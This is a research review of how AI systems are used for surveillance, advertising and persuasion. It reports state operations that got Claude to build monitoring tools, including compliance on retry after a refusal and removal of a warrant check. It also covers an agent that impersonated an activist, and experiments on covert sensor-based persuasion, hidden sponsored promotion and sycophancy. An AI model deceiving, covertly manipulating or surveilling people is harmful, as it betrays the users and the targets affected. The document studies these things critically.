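| Time limits | A five-year limit applies unless staff have reviewed the material and marked it as possibly useful | Staff mark more material as useful, in case a model later finds a connection in it |
| Masking | Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and the agency logs requests to see the name | The model works out the name from the rest of the reports, leaving no request to log |
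| Search rules | Searching for an American by name or email address triggers restrictions and leaves a record | The model searches by meaning and finds her without anyone entering her name |

These predictions are based on how the models work, and Patel cites no case in which an agency has evaded the rules this way. An agency could probably repair some of the damage by logging every question staff put to the model and every message it retrieved, which would give auditors more records than they have now. However, the government has disclosed little about what it does. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced his predecessor's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but does not explain how agencies should ensure it.

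### The September reports about Claude

In September 2026 news outlets, including Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), reported that governments were using Claude to turn bulk data into lists of targets. The original source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes surveillance operations that the company found and shut out between January and July. The table lists six of these operations.

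| Operation | What the users had Claude do | Who Anthropic believes they were |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | Write the software for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | A consultant working with the state intelligence service |
| Iran | Analyse 155,216 tweets, pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, and write surveillance tools | Two units tied to domestic security bodies |
| China, police | Name ten private citizens as targets for "control" | A police academy student linked to a city's cyber police |
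| China, religion | Compile files on religious leaders and believers, including weaknesses to exploit | A government-aligned intelligence operation |
| China, Uyghurs in Syria | Profile people from chat groups and draft messages to recruit them as informants | Probably a contractor for state security (low confidence) |
| Persian Gulf | Sort social media users by location, demographic group and politics | A surveillance company, or someone acting for it |

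This is strong evidence that such operations exist, because Anthropic could read what the users typed. Anthropic's conclusions about who the users worked for are less certain, and news coverage overstated some of them. Axios wrote that the Chinese government used Claude to score social media posts for political sensitivity and then pick targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Anthropic's own summary also combines the scoring and the targeting. In its detailed accounts, the scoring was mostly for a contractor's daily news briefings, while the ten names came from the police academy student. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten people.

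Claude refused some of the requests. It at first refused to produce a report for the student, but complied when the student tried again. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but wrote many of their surveillance tools, presumably because a request for software is less obviously harmful than a request for a file on a dissident. In Mali, the consultant had Claude remove a warrant check from the component that writes a file on any phone number. The finished system runs on other models on local computers, so banning the consultant did not stop it.

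The operations support the prediction that AI will make profiling cheaper. Anthropic reports that a Chinese religious affairs unit which once needed many teams of analysts now consists of one office producing thousands of investigations a month. All the operations were possible with models weaker than Anthropic's best. The evidence is mixed on the further prediction that institutions will then examine people they would once have left alone. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, and nearly all the operations targeted groups that the same governments had pursued for decades. Mali's system is the clearest exception, since it covers every mobile network in the country.

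Some users used AI to talk to people as well as watch them. The operator in the Syrian case spoke no Arabic but used Claude to converse in the local dialect with people chosen partly for their money troubles or separation from their families. Anthropic also found people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group running a shared agent with long-term memory files. The agent read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then impersonated him in live conversations with his contacts. The group also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. This campaign combined memory, inference and action against people who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI system. Anthropic gives no measure of whether it changed anyone's mind.

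### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US military disputed whether the company could forbid its own government to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Claude was the first leading AI model on the military's classified networks, and Anthropic's contract excluded both uses. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

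Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused to remove the restrictions on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but objected to mass surveillance of Americans even where it is legal, arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. He also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions. The government then applied the supply chain label, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

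Amodei's statement is good evidence of what Anthropic refused, but it does not show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. The most specific claim about what the Pentagon wanted comes from the New York Times, quoted in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*. The newspaper reported that officials wanted to use Claude to collect and analyze bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. The Spokesman-Review, citing the same reporting, adds that Anthropic had agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic responded to that paper's requests for comment. The claim about commercial data is consistent with Amodei's statement, whose main example is purchased data, but it remains an allegation.

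Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that no extra restriction was needed because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. But according to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count bulk purchases of commercial data as surveillance. Under that definition, officials could use a model to search the movements of millions of people and still truthfully deny conducting mass domestic surveillance.

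Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one in a parallel case. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and the majority thought the Pentagon could treat that as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Amodei had written that, to Anthropic's knowledge, its two exclusions had not held up the military's adoption of Claude. Both accounts could be accurate if the blocked tasks were few or had nothing to do with the exclusions. Neither ruling settles whether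 the Pentagon may use AI to search data it has bought.

The Pentagon had other suppliers, and in May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* notes that the contract does not cover the National Security Agency. The main uncertainty is again how the agreement treats bought data. Despite the new agreements, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement for Claude. A supplier's refusal can evidently cause the government difficulty for some months, so it has some value as a safeguard, though less than a law that binds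 every supplier.

### Officials' case for these tools

One of the two main arguments officials make is about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control of military systems belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company." Many people who dislike mass surveillance could accept this, because a company's owners can change its policy whenever they like, and voters have no say in it. The argument supports letting elected officials set the limits, which helps only if they do so.

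The other argument is about usefulness. US government task forces have warned for decades that the intelligence agencies would fall behind if they ignored openly available data about adversaries. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 described AI as a way to summarise material and find important information in very large collections. An analyst looking for one weapons shipment in a million documents obviously needs such a tool, but it is less clear that she needs the browsing histories of people in her own country who are not suspected of anything.

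The best evidence that agencies can use AI with restraint comes from New Zealand, where an independent inspector with access to classified records examined the country's two intelligence agencies. Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, found that neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. They used it mostly to save time, such as by sorting large, messy datasets for people to examine. Staff seemed to understand that a person had to verify the results, and a panel of technical and legal specialists was drawing up a framework for AI risks.

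Horsley did find weaknesses in the agencies' guidance, which was scattered across their filing systems and did not always explain the risks well. New Zealand's intelligence law also does not mention AI. An agency needs a warrant to bug a house, but the warrant does not govern how AI may analyse the recordings. Two small agencies are a poor guide to what larger ones do, and the public summary leaves out the technical details. Unlike most outside commentators on intelligence agencies, however, Horsley had seen the evidence for his conclusions.

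### Employers

Some large employers use AI to analyse what their staff write to one another. CNBC reported in February 2024 that Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and others were customers of Aware, whose software examines messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware said its data covered more than three million employees. It also said that its analytics product reported the mood of groups, such as how workers in one region felt about a new policy, without naming individuals, but that a separate product for investigations could name them.

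CNBC's report shows that this kind of analysis was being sold and used before today's agents existed. The assurance about anonymity came from the seller, and it means less in a small group. A manager who learns that morale has collapsed in an office of four people can probably guess whose messages led to that finding.

Newer models could answer questions about individuals, such as who seems likely to resign or join a union. Jeong and colleagues found in experiments that most workplace agents can be set up to report on the people who use them, but the experiments did not measure how many employers have done so. Employers rarely publish these settings, and staff may have no way to see them.

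Researchers have better evidence about the effects of older kinds of monitoring. In 2022 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined earlier studies of electronic monitoring at work and found no sign that it improved performance, but slightly higher stress among the people monitored. These averages may not apply to AI systems that read the content of messages, which could be more useful to managers than software that counts keystrokes, and also more stressful for staff.

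### Advertisers

Meta confirmed in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its general chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect on 16 December 2025. In Meta's example, a user chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for boots. People who used the chatbot could not opt out, although Meta did not initially apply the policy in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target advertisements.

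Meta keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems but has the opposite policy for another of its assistants. A user who asks the other assistant about running shoes may therefore see advertisements for them. The exclusion of sensitive subjects also doesn't cover inferences. The man in the diabetes example never mentioned an illness, and a system that left out every conversation about health could still learn that people who ask about glasses and running shoes, as he did, tend to buy certain products.

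OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. At the start of the test, it matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation and could also draw on past chats. Users could turn off this personalisation, and subscribers to the more expensive plans saw no advertisements. OpenAI said that payment would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not receive people's conversations, though a person's past chats could still affect which advertisement appeared beside a reply.

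AI assistants in web browsers can collect information that users never type into a chat. In 2025 Yash Vekaria and colleagues recorded the data that popular AI browser extensions sent over the internet. The extensions often sent their makers' servers the full contents of the page a user was viewing, and sometimes what the user had entered in a form. They did this even on pages with private information, such as health records. Some extensions also sent users' questions and identifying codes to outside trackers such as Google Analytics.

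The researchers also found that several assistants used this information to infer traits such as a user's age, gender or income, and tailored later answers on unrelated websites to those traits. The recordings are direct evidence only of what left the browser, not of what happened afterwards on the companies' servers. The audit therefore establishes tracking and personalisation, but not that anyone used the profiles to sell advertising.

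### Secrecy and missing outcomes

Most evidence about intelligence agencies' use of AI is indirect. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study that focuses on the United Kingdom, relies on leaked documents, vague procurement notices and public statements. It concludes that agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can "likely" map people's relationships and predict their movements. The hedging is appropriate because a procurement notice can show that an agency wanted a capability, but not that the product worked or whom the agency used it on. The study has stronger evidence for its finding that British governments have repeatedly exempted the intelligence agencies from rules on AI.

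Readers of official publications can also mistake plans for practice. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, recommends considering how AI could make intelligence officers better at persuading potential agents. This shows only that someone in the field has proposed the idea.

Companies disclose what suits them, too. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases for its report and that they are not typical of misuse. It can describe only what happened on its own service, and it looks better reporting operations it stopped than those it missed. The report still includes several embarrassing failures of Claude's safeguards, which makes it more credible. Such reports may become less useful as evidence. Klein told Axios that some users move to openly available models once Anthropic's restrictions become too inconvenient. When an agency runs such a model on its own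 computers, as Mali's does, no AI company can read the requests.

The largest gap in the public record is what happened to the people affected. There is no public count of how many people an agency questioned, detained or refused a visa because of a language model's output, or how many of them it had misidentified. Some errors may be impossible to count. Patel points out that if a model flags someone as a future attacker and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack. An agency could easily collect other figures, and an inspector with Horsley's access could ask for them. These include how many people it uses models to search for, how many results its staff act on and how often those results turn out to name the wrong person.

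## Experiments on whether personal knowledge makes AI more persuasive

It is unclear whether the agent that impersonated an Iranian activist changed anyone's mind, but randomised experiments can measure such changes. In the fairest test, researchers give some people an AI system that has information about them and give others the same system without that information, then compare how far their opinions or choices move. Several well-known studies made a different comparison, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

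### Personalised AI against human persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report the most cited result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They recruited 900 people for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

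Participants had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent's side when they debated GPT-4 with the six facts than when they debated a human without them (95% confidence interval: 26% to 161%).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.2% increase in the odds does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81.2% more people. If one in three participants gave the opponent's side a 4 or 5 after debating a human, the odds would be 1 to 2, or 0.5. An 81.2% increase with GPT-4 would bring the odds to about 0.91, raising the share of participants from 33% to 48%.

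The study's other headline figure, that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, is the same result expressed as a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644). It excludes cases in which the two were equally persuasive.

The researchers measured what the personal facts contributed by comparing GPT-4 with and without them. They first reported a statistically significant difference, but they had made a calculation error. In the corrected analysis (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*), the facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. With only 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, the experiment was too small to distinguish no effect from a very large one.

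Two other details make the result harder to apply to everyday assistants. Participants in every condition except personalised GPT-4 tended to move towards the side they had been assigned to argue, so part of personalised GPT-4's advantage may come from stopping people from persuading themselves. The researchers also found that GPT-4's arguments differed little in style whether or not it had the personal facts.

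Research on advertising has the same problem with comparisons. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had a model write advertisements tailored to people with particular personality traits. Participants preferred these to advertisements by human experts 51.1% of the time, roughly a tie. In a second study, the AI advertisements used general techniques, such as appeals to authority, and participants preferred them 59.1% of the time. Neither study compared tailored and untailored AI advertisements for the same product, so the difference between the two results does not show that tailoring is useless.

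*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only one of the twelve pooled results, from the GPT-4 debates, involved personalisation, and it covered 300 of the 17,422 participants. The search ended in May 2025 and excluded studies without a human comparison, so the meta-analysis missed some relevant work. It still shows how little evidence supported confident claims that personalised AI outperforms people.

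### The same AI with and without personal data

The largest direct test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

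The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. The other two used training methods that also drew on nine demographic and political details, such as age and party affiliation.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of the three methods added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by roughly a twentieth.

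Other changes to the AI increased persuasiveness much more. Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from general text, raised it by up to 51%. In one version, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the participant's opinion most, and the system sent that one. With this method, a small model that anyone can download shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6. Changing the instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

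When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the model was persuasive, since telling another model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

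The small effect of personalisation is good evidence about the kinds of information the researchers supplied, but weaker evidence about personal knowledge in general. Even the "unpersonalised" models could learn about participants during the conversation, so the experiment measured what prior information adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal. Someone who writes "my mother waited nine months for a hip operation", for example, reveals more about her views on health care than her age and party would. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, perhaps partly because the models could respond to what people wrote.

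An average gain of 0.43 points could still be worthwhile for a political campaign, since using a model to tailor a million messages costs little more than writing them. But the campaign would probably gain more by choosing a better model or better instructions.

Studies without an untailored control group can easily overestimate the effect of personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three political experiments in which Lin and colleagues gave every participant personalised answers. A later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When Lin and colleagues added a control group in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference between the groups.

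Some studies with the right comparison have found that tailoring helps. In four studies with 1,788 people, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the recipient were more influential than generic ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). The messages matched psychological traits such as personality, and the outcomes included people's ratings of the messages and their willingness to pay or donate (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026). Tailoring might have worked better here than in the political experiments because personality may be a better guide than age or party to what persuades someone, and because an AI that sends a single message can't learn about its reader during a conversation.

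### When tailoring backfires

An assistant can also use personal information badly. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued to participants that the experts had exaggerated the danger.

The assistant always used the same arguments but presented them in four ways. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. In each tone, it either explained the arguments plainly or used comparisons from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. It introduced these comparisons with phrases such as "Let me explain it based on your background in [nursing]."

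The neutral assistant with no tailoring reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only tailoring or only warmth weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. These differences did not clearly affect what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had at first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

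Yazan and colleagues suggest that the comparisons diluted the argument by making each answer longer without adding anything new about flooding. That seems plausible. A nurse can understand a budget without a hospital metaphor, and she may become suspicious if an assistant announces that it is using her background. The experiment therefore tested clumsy tailoring, and it leaves open what would happen if an assistant used her history to choose a different argument.

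Mistaken tailoring is another risk. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed participants six social media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. People wrote half of the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

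In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts did worse than correctly tailored ones. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. Tailoring therefore gained about a quarter of a cent per post. However, participants rated GPT-4.5's correctly tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and its wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive (4.55).

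Whether tailoring pays depends on how often the profile is right. Let G be what a correctly tailored message gains over a generic one, L what a wrongly tailored message loses, and q the probability that the profile is correct. Tailoring helps on average only if

q > L / (G + L)

In the second experiment, G was 2.6 percentage points of the bonus and L was only 0.1, so tailoring would be worthwhile even if the profile were right just 4% of the time. If the aim were to earn high ratings for AI-written posts, G would be about zero and tailoring would never be worth the risk.

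Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories showed that profiles are often wrong in practice. In the charity experiments, the false profile reversed every trait, so an older religious conservative man could receive an appeal written for a young secular left-wing woman. A wrong guess about one trait might do less damage. A company could also avoid some of the damage by tailoring messages only when it was confident about the person.

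### Demographic labels and personal histories

Most of these experiments gave the AI a few labels, whereas an assistant with memory may have years of conversations with a user. Researchers can test whether such a history contains more useful information by checking whether it helps a model predict what will persuade the user.

In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied whether personal knowledge makes AI more persuasive, using the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. People there post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers collected what each person had previously written on Reddit and built a system that works in three steps.

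1. It reads the new post and works out what would be useful to know about the writer. For a post about health policy, that might be whether she values personal freedom above collective benefit.
2. It searches her old posts and comments for evidence and summarises what it finds in a short profile.
3. A second model reads the profile, the new post and a reply, and predicts whether the reply will change her mind.

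The profile raised Llama 3.3's F1 score from 33% to 47%. General-purpose profiles raised it to 41% at best, and they cut GPT-4o mini's score from 25% to 11% or less. A long history seems to help only if the system can find the parts relevant to the question, which an assistant's memory must also do.

The improvement looks smaller on another measure, the chance that the model ranks a successful reply above an unsuccessful one. This rose only from 65% to 68% for Llama and fell slightly for GPT-4o mini. The models also only had to predict whether existing replies would persuade, which is easier than using the profile to write a more persuasive one.

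*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment involving hostile Reddit users. Replies that took account of the user's history and the conversation were rated more likely to bring the person back to civil discussion than generic AI replies. This is some evidence that personal knowledge makes AI more persuasive, but the ratings do not show that the users calmed down.

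Time might matter as much as the amount of information. In a single session, a model has no chance to learn which approaches work on someone and reuse them later, which Muse's notes on nudges are meant to make possible. Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people through five days of conversations, with and without memory, but they studied advice and disclosure, not attempts to argue people out of their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after a single conversation, but it does not show whether a second conversation with an AI that remembered the first would add to that effect.

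### Adapting to signals people cannot hide

People can choose what to tell an assistant, but they have little control over their pupils or pulse. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could use such signals to persuade people who did not know it was receiving them.

The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors. Each held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. The participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation. They wore the same headset throughout,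 so they could not tell from the equipment when the model was using the measurements.

While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started with a neutral opinion. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further with the signals, on a seven-point scale.

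These effects are large for a persuasion experiment, and the small sample is a reason to doubt their size. The design also leaves the cause unclear. When the researchers removed the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. With both in place, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements. Perhaps people found a more assertive chatbot more convincing, regardless of whether it responded to their pulse.

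A preliminary test counts somewhat against this explanation. Judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and the instruction to use them, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. But the judges assessed the replies, not whether they changed anyone's opinion. A better control would give the model the same instructions with heart-rate data recorded from somebody else. If the model persuaded people just as well with that data, its persuasiveness would not depend on their own signals.

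Telling people about the sensing may not have protected them much. Their ratings of the chatbot fell, but the researchers found no clear sign that participants' opinions moved less. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Disclosure always came halfway through, so its effect is hard to separate from tiredness or growing familiarity with the chatbot.

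### Advertisements hidden in a chatbot's answers

The secret sensing is closer to manipulation than the political debates were, because people could not take into account an influence they did not know about. Hidden advertising raises the same concern in a more ordinary setting.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the others. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

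| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

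The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Most failures to detect the promotion came from people who noticed no bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade participants and there was no label, only 22% noticed any bias, but they were usually right about which books it favoured.

Placing sponsored books first had little effect in either format. The large increase came when the chatbot argued for them. In the example of Layla and her boxing gloves, an assistant that only reorders its suggestions might therefore influence her much less than one that also tells her why the first pair is right for her.

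The experiment strongly supports half of the prediction about agents and their providers, that users usually fail to notice when a system favours the provider's options. It does not test whether real providers make their systems favour those options, because the researchers instructed the models to promote the books.

It is harder to say whether the chatbots manipulated people. Three of the chatbot conditions kept the sponsorship secret, and most people would want to know about it. But secrecy does not seem to be the main reason the chatbot persuaded people, since the warning and labels lowered the rate by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, probably because a chatbot that must seem impartial cannot push as hard.

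The participants' later choices also suggest that many were content with their books. They could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else, roughly a third of the time. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Those who still kept their books may have liked them, or may not have thought a dollar worth the trouble.

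The researchers did not vary how much the chatbot knew about its users, so they did not test whether memory would have raised the 61%. The results do show that a chatbot can redirect a purchase without a long record of the buyer. During the conversation, someone choosing a book tells the chatbot what she enjoys, and it can use that to present a sponsored title as a good match.

Meguellati and colleagues describe work in which Tang and colleagues placed personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies. People often failed to notice undisclosed advertisements, but when the chatbot disclosed them, people trusted it less and found it more intrusive. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to keep its advertisements inconspicuous unless the law requires otherwise.

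### Memory and excessive agreement

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Persuasion experiments are badly suited to detecting this because they usually instruct the AI to argue against the participant and measure how far the participant moves towards the AI's position. A sycophantic assistant would instead make participants more certain of the views they already hold.

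Memory could make the problem worse. Suppose a woman has complained to her assistant for months that her sister is unreliable, then describes a new quarrel and asks who was in the wrong. An assistant that remembers the complaints may side with her more readily than one that has only her account of this quarrel. But memory could also make the assistant less agreeable if the assistant retrieved her earlier admission that she had forgotten her sister's birthday.

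Existing research on flattering advice shows why this matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. In later experiments, such advice weakened people's intentions to act considerately in conflicts with others. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, found that training models to sound warmer can make them more sycophantic and less accurate. A provider that wants its assistant to feel like a friend who knows the user could therefore, through the assistant's tone, make it agree with the user more, even if the stored facts had no effect.

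To isolate the effect of memory, researchers could put the same question to the same model three times, once with the user's own memories, once with a stranger's and once with none. If a stranger's memories made the model agree with the user as much as the user's own did, the cause would be the extra text in the context window, not knowledge of the person. The questions would need answers that should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a calculation is correct. On other questions, agreement can be an appropriate use of memory, as when an assistant remembers that a user is vegetarian and agrees that she should skip the steakhouse.

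## Trials that follow users over days and weeks

A single conversation can change an opinion, but attachment and reliance take longer to develop. In several recent trials, researchers randomly assigned people to different AI systems, or to different ways of using one, and followed them for five days to five weeks. Some tested the prediction that memory and personalisation make users more attached to an assistant and more reliant on it, and the results so far have mostly not supported it. How hard an AI system tries to befriend its users seems to matter more than how much it remembers about them.

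### An adjustable dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, in which 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters such as health and relationships, and the other half discussed UK policy. The model remembered earlier conversations for half of the participants. It also varied in how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how much it tried to build a personal bond by showing emotion, claiming experiences of its own or expressing attachment. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the model.

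The researchers controlled relationship-seeking with a dial. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained one more list, called a steering vector, that captures the difference between warm, personal replies and cool, formal ones. Partway through the model's processing, their software made this change:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's own list of numbers, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the software adds the vector, at λ = −1 it subtracts it, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

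An instruction such as "be friendly" would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted models that had only been given instructions about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted strongly steered models less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that stronger steering made the models seem steadily more sociable and that their replies stayed coherent.

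The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. As the dose rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking could come from the model agreeing with people more.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone may keep checking a social media feed long after it has stopped being fun.

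Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate how much they liked the model, from 0 to 100, after every conversation. In the first session, people with relationship-seeking models (doses above zero) rated them 11 points more engaging than people with relationship-avoiding models (doses below zero) rated theirs. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because the first group found its models slightly less engaging and the second found its models more engaging. Averaged over the month, both groups rated their models about equally helpful.

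To measure wanting, the researchers asked people each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This separation distress was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster at higher doses, even though people increasingly felt that the AI did not understand them. Participants who had used relationship-seeking models also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

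Much of the rise in distress came in the last week, when daily access was about to end. Losing a paid routine may have upset some people, but it can't explain the 6-point difference between the groups, because everyone received the same pay.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.5, and the model with the highest dose put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found that the typical one released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28, already more than halfway to the dose with the strongest effects.

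The evidence from behaviour is weaker than the evidence from questionnaires. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. 44% said goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. The odds were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the model in only one session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. But on average, people with relationship-seeking models were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones.

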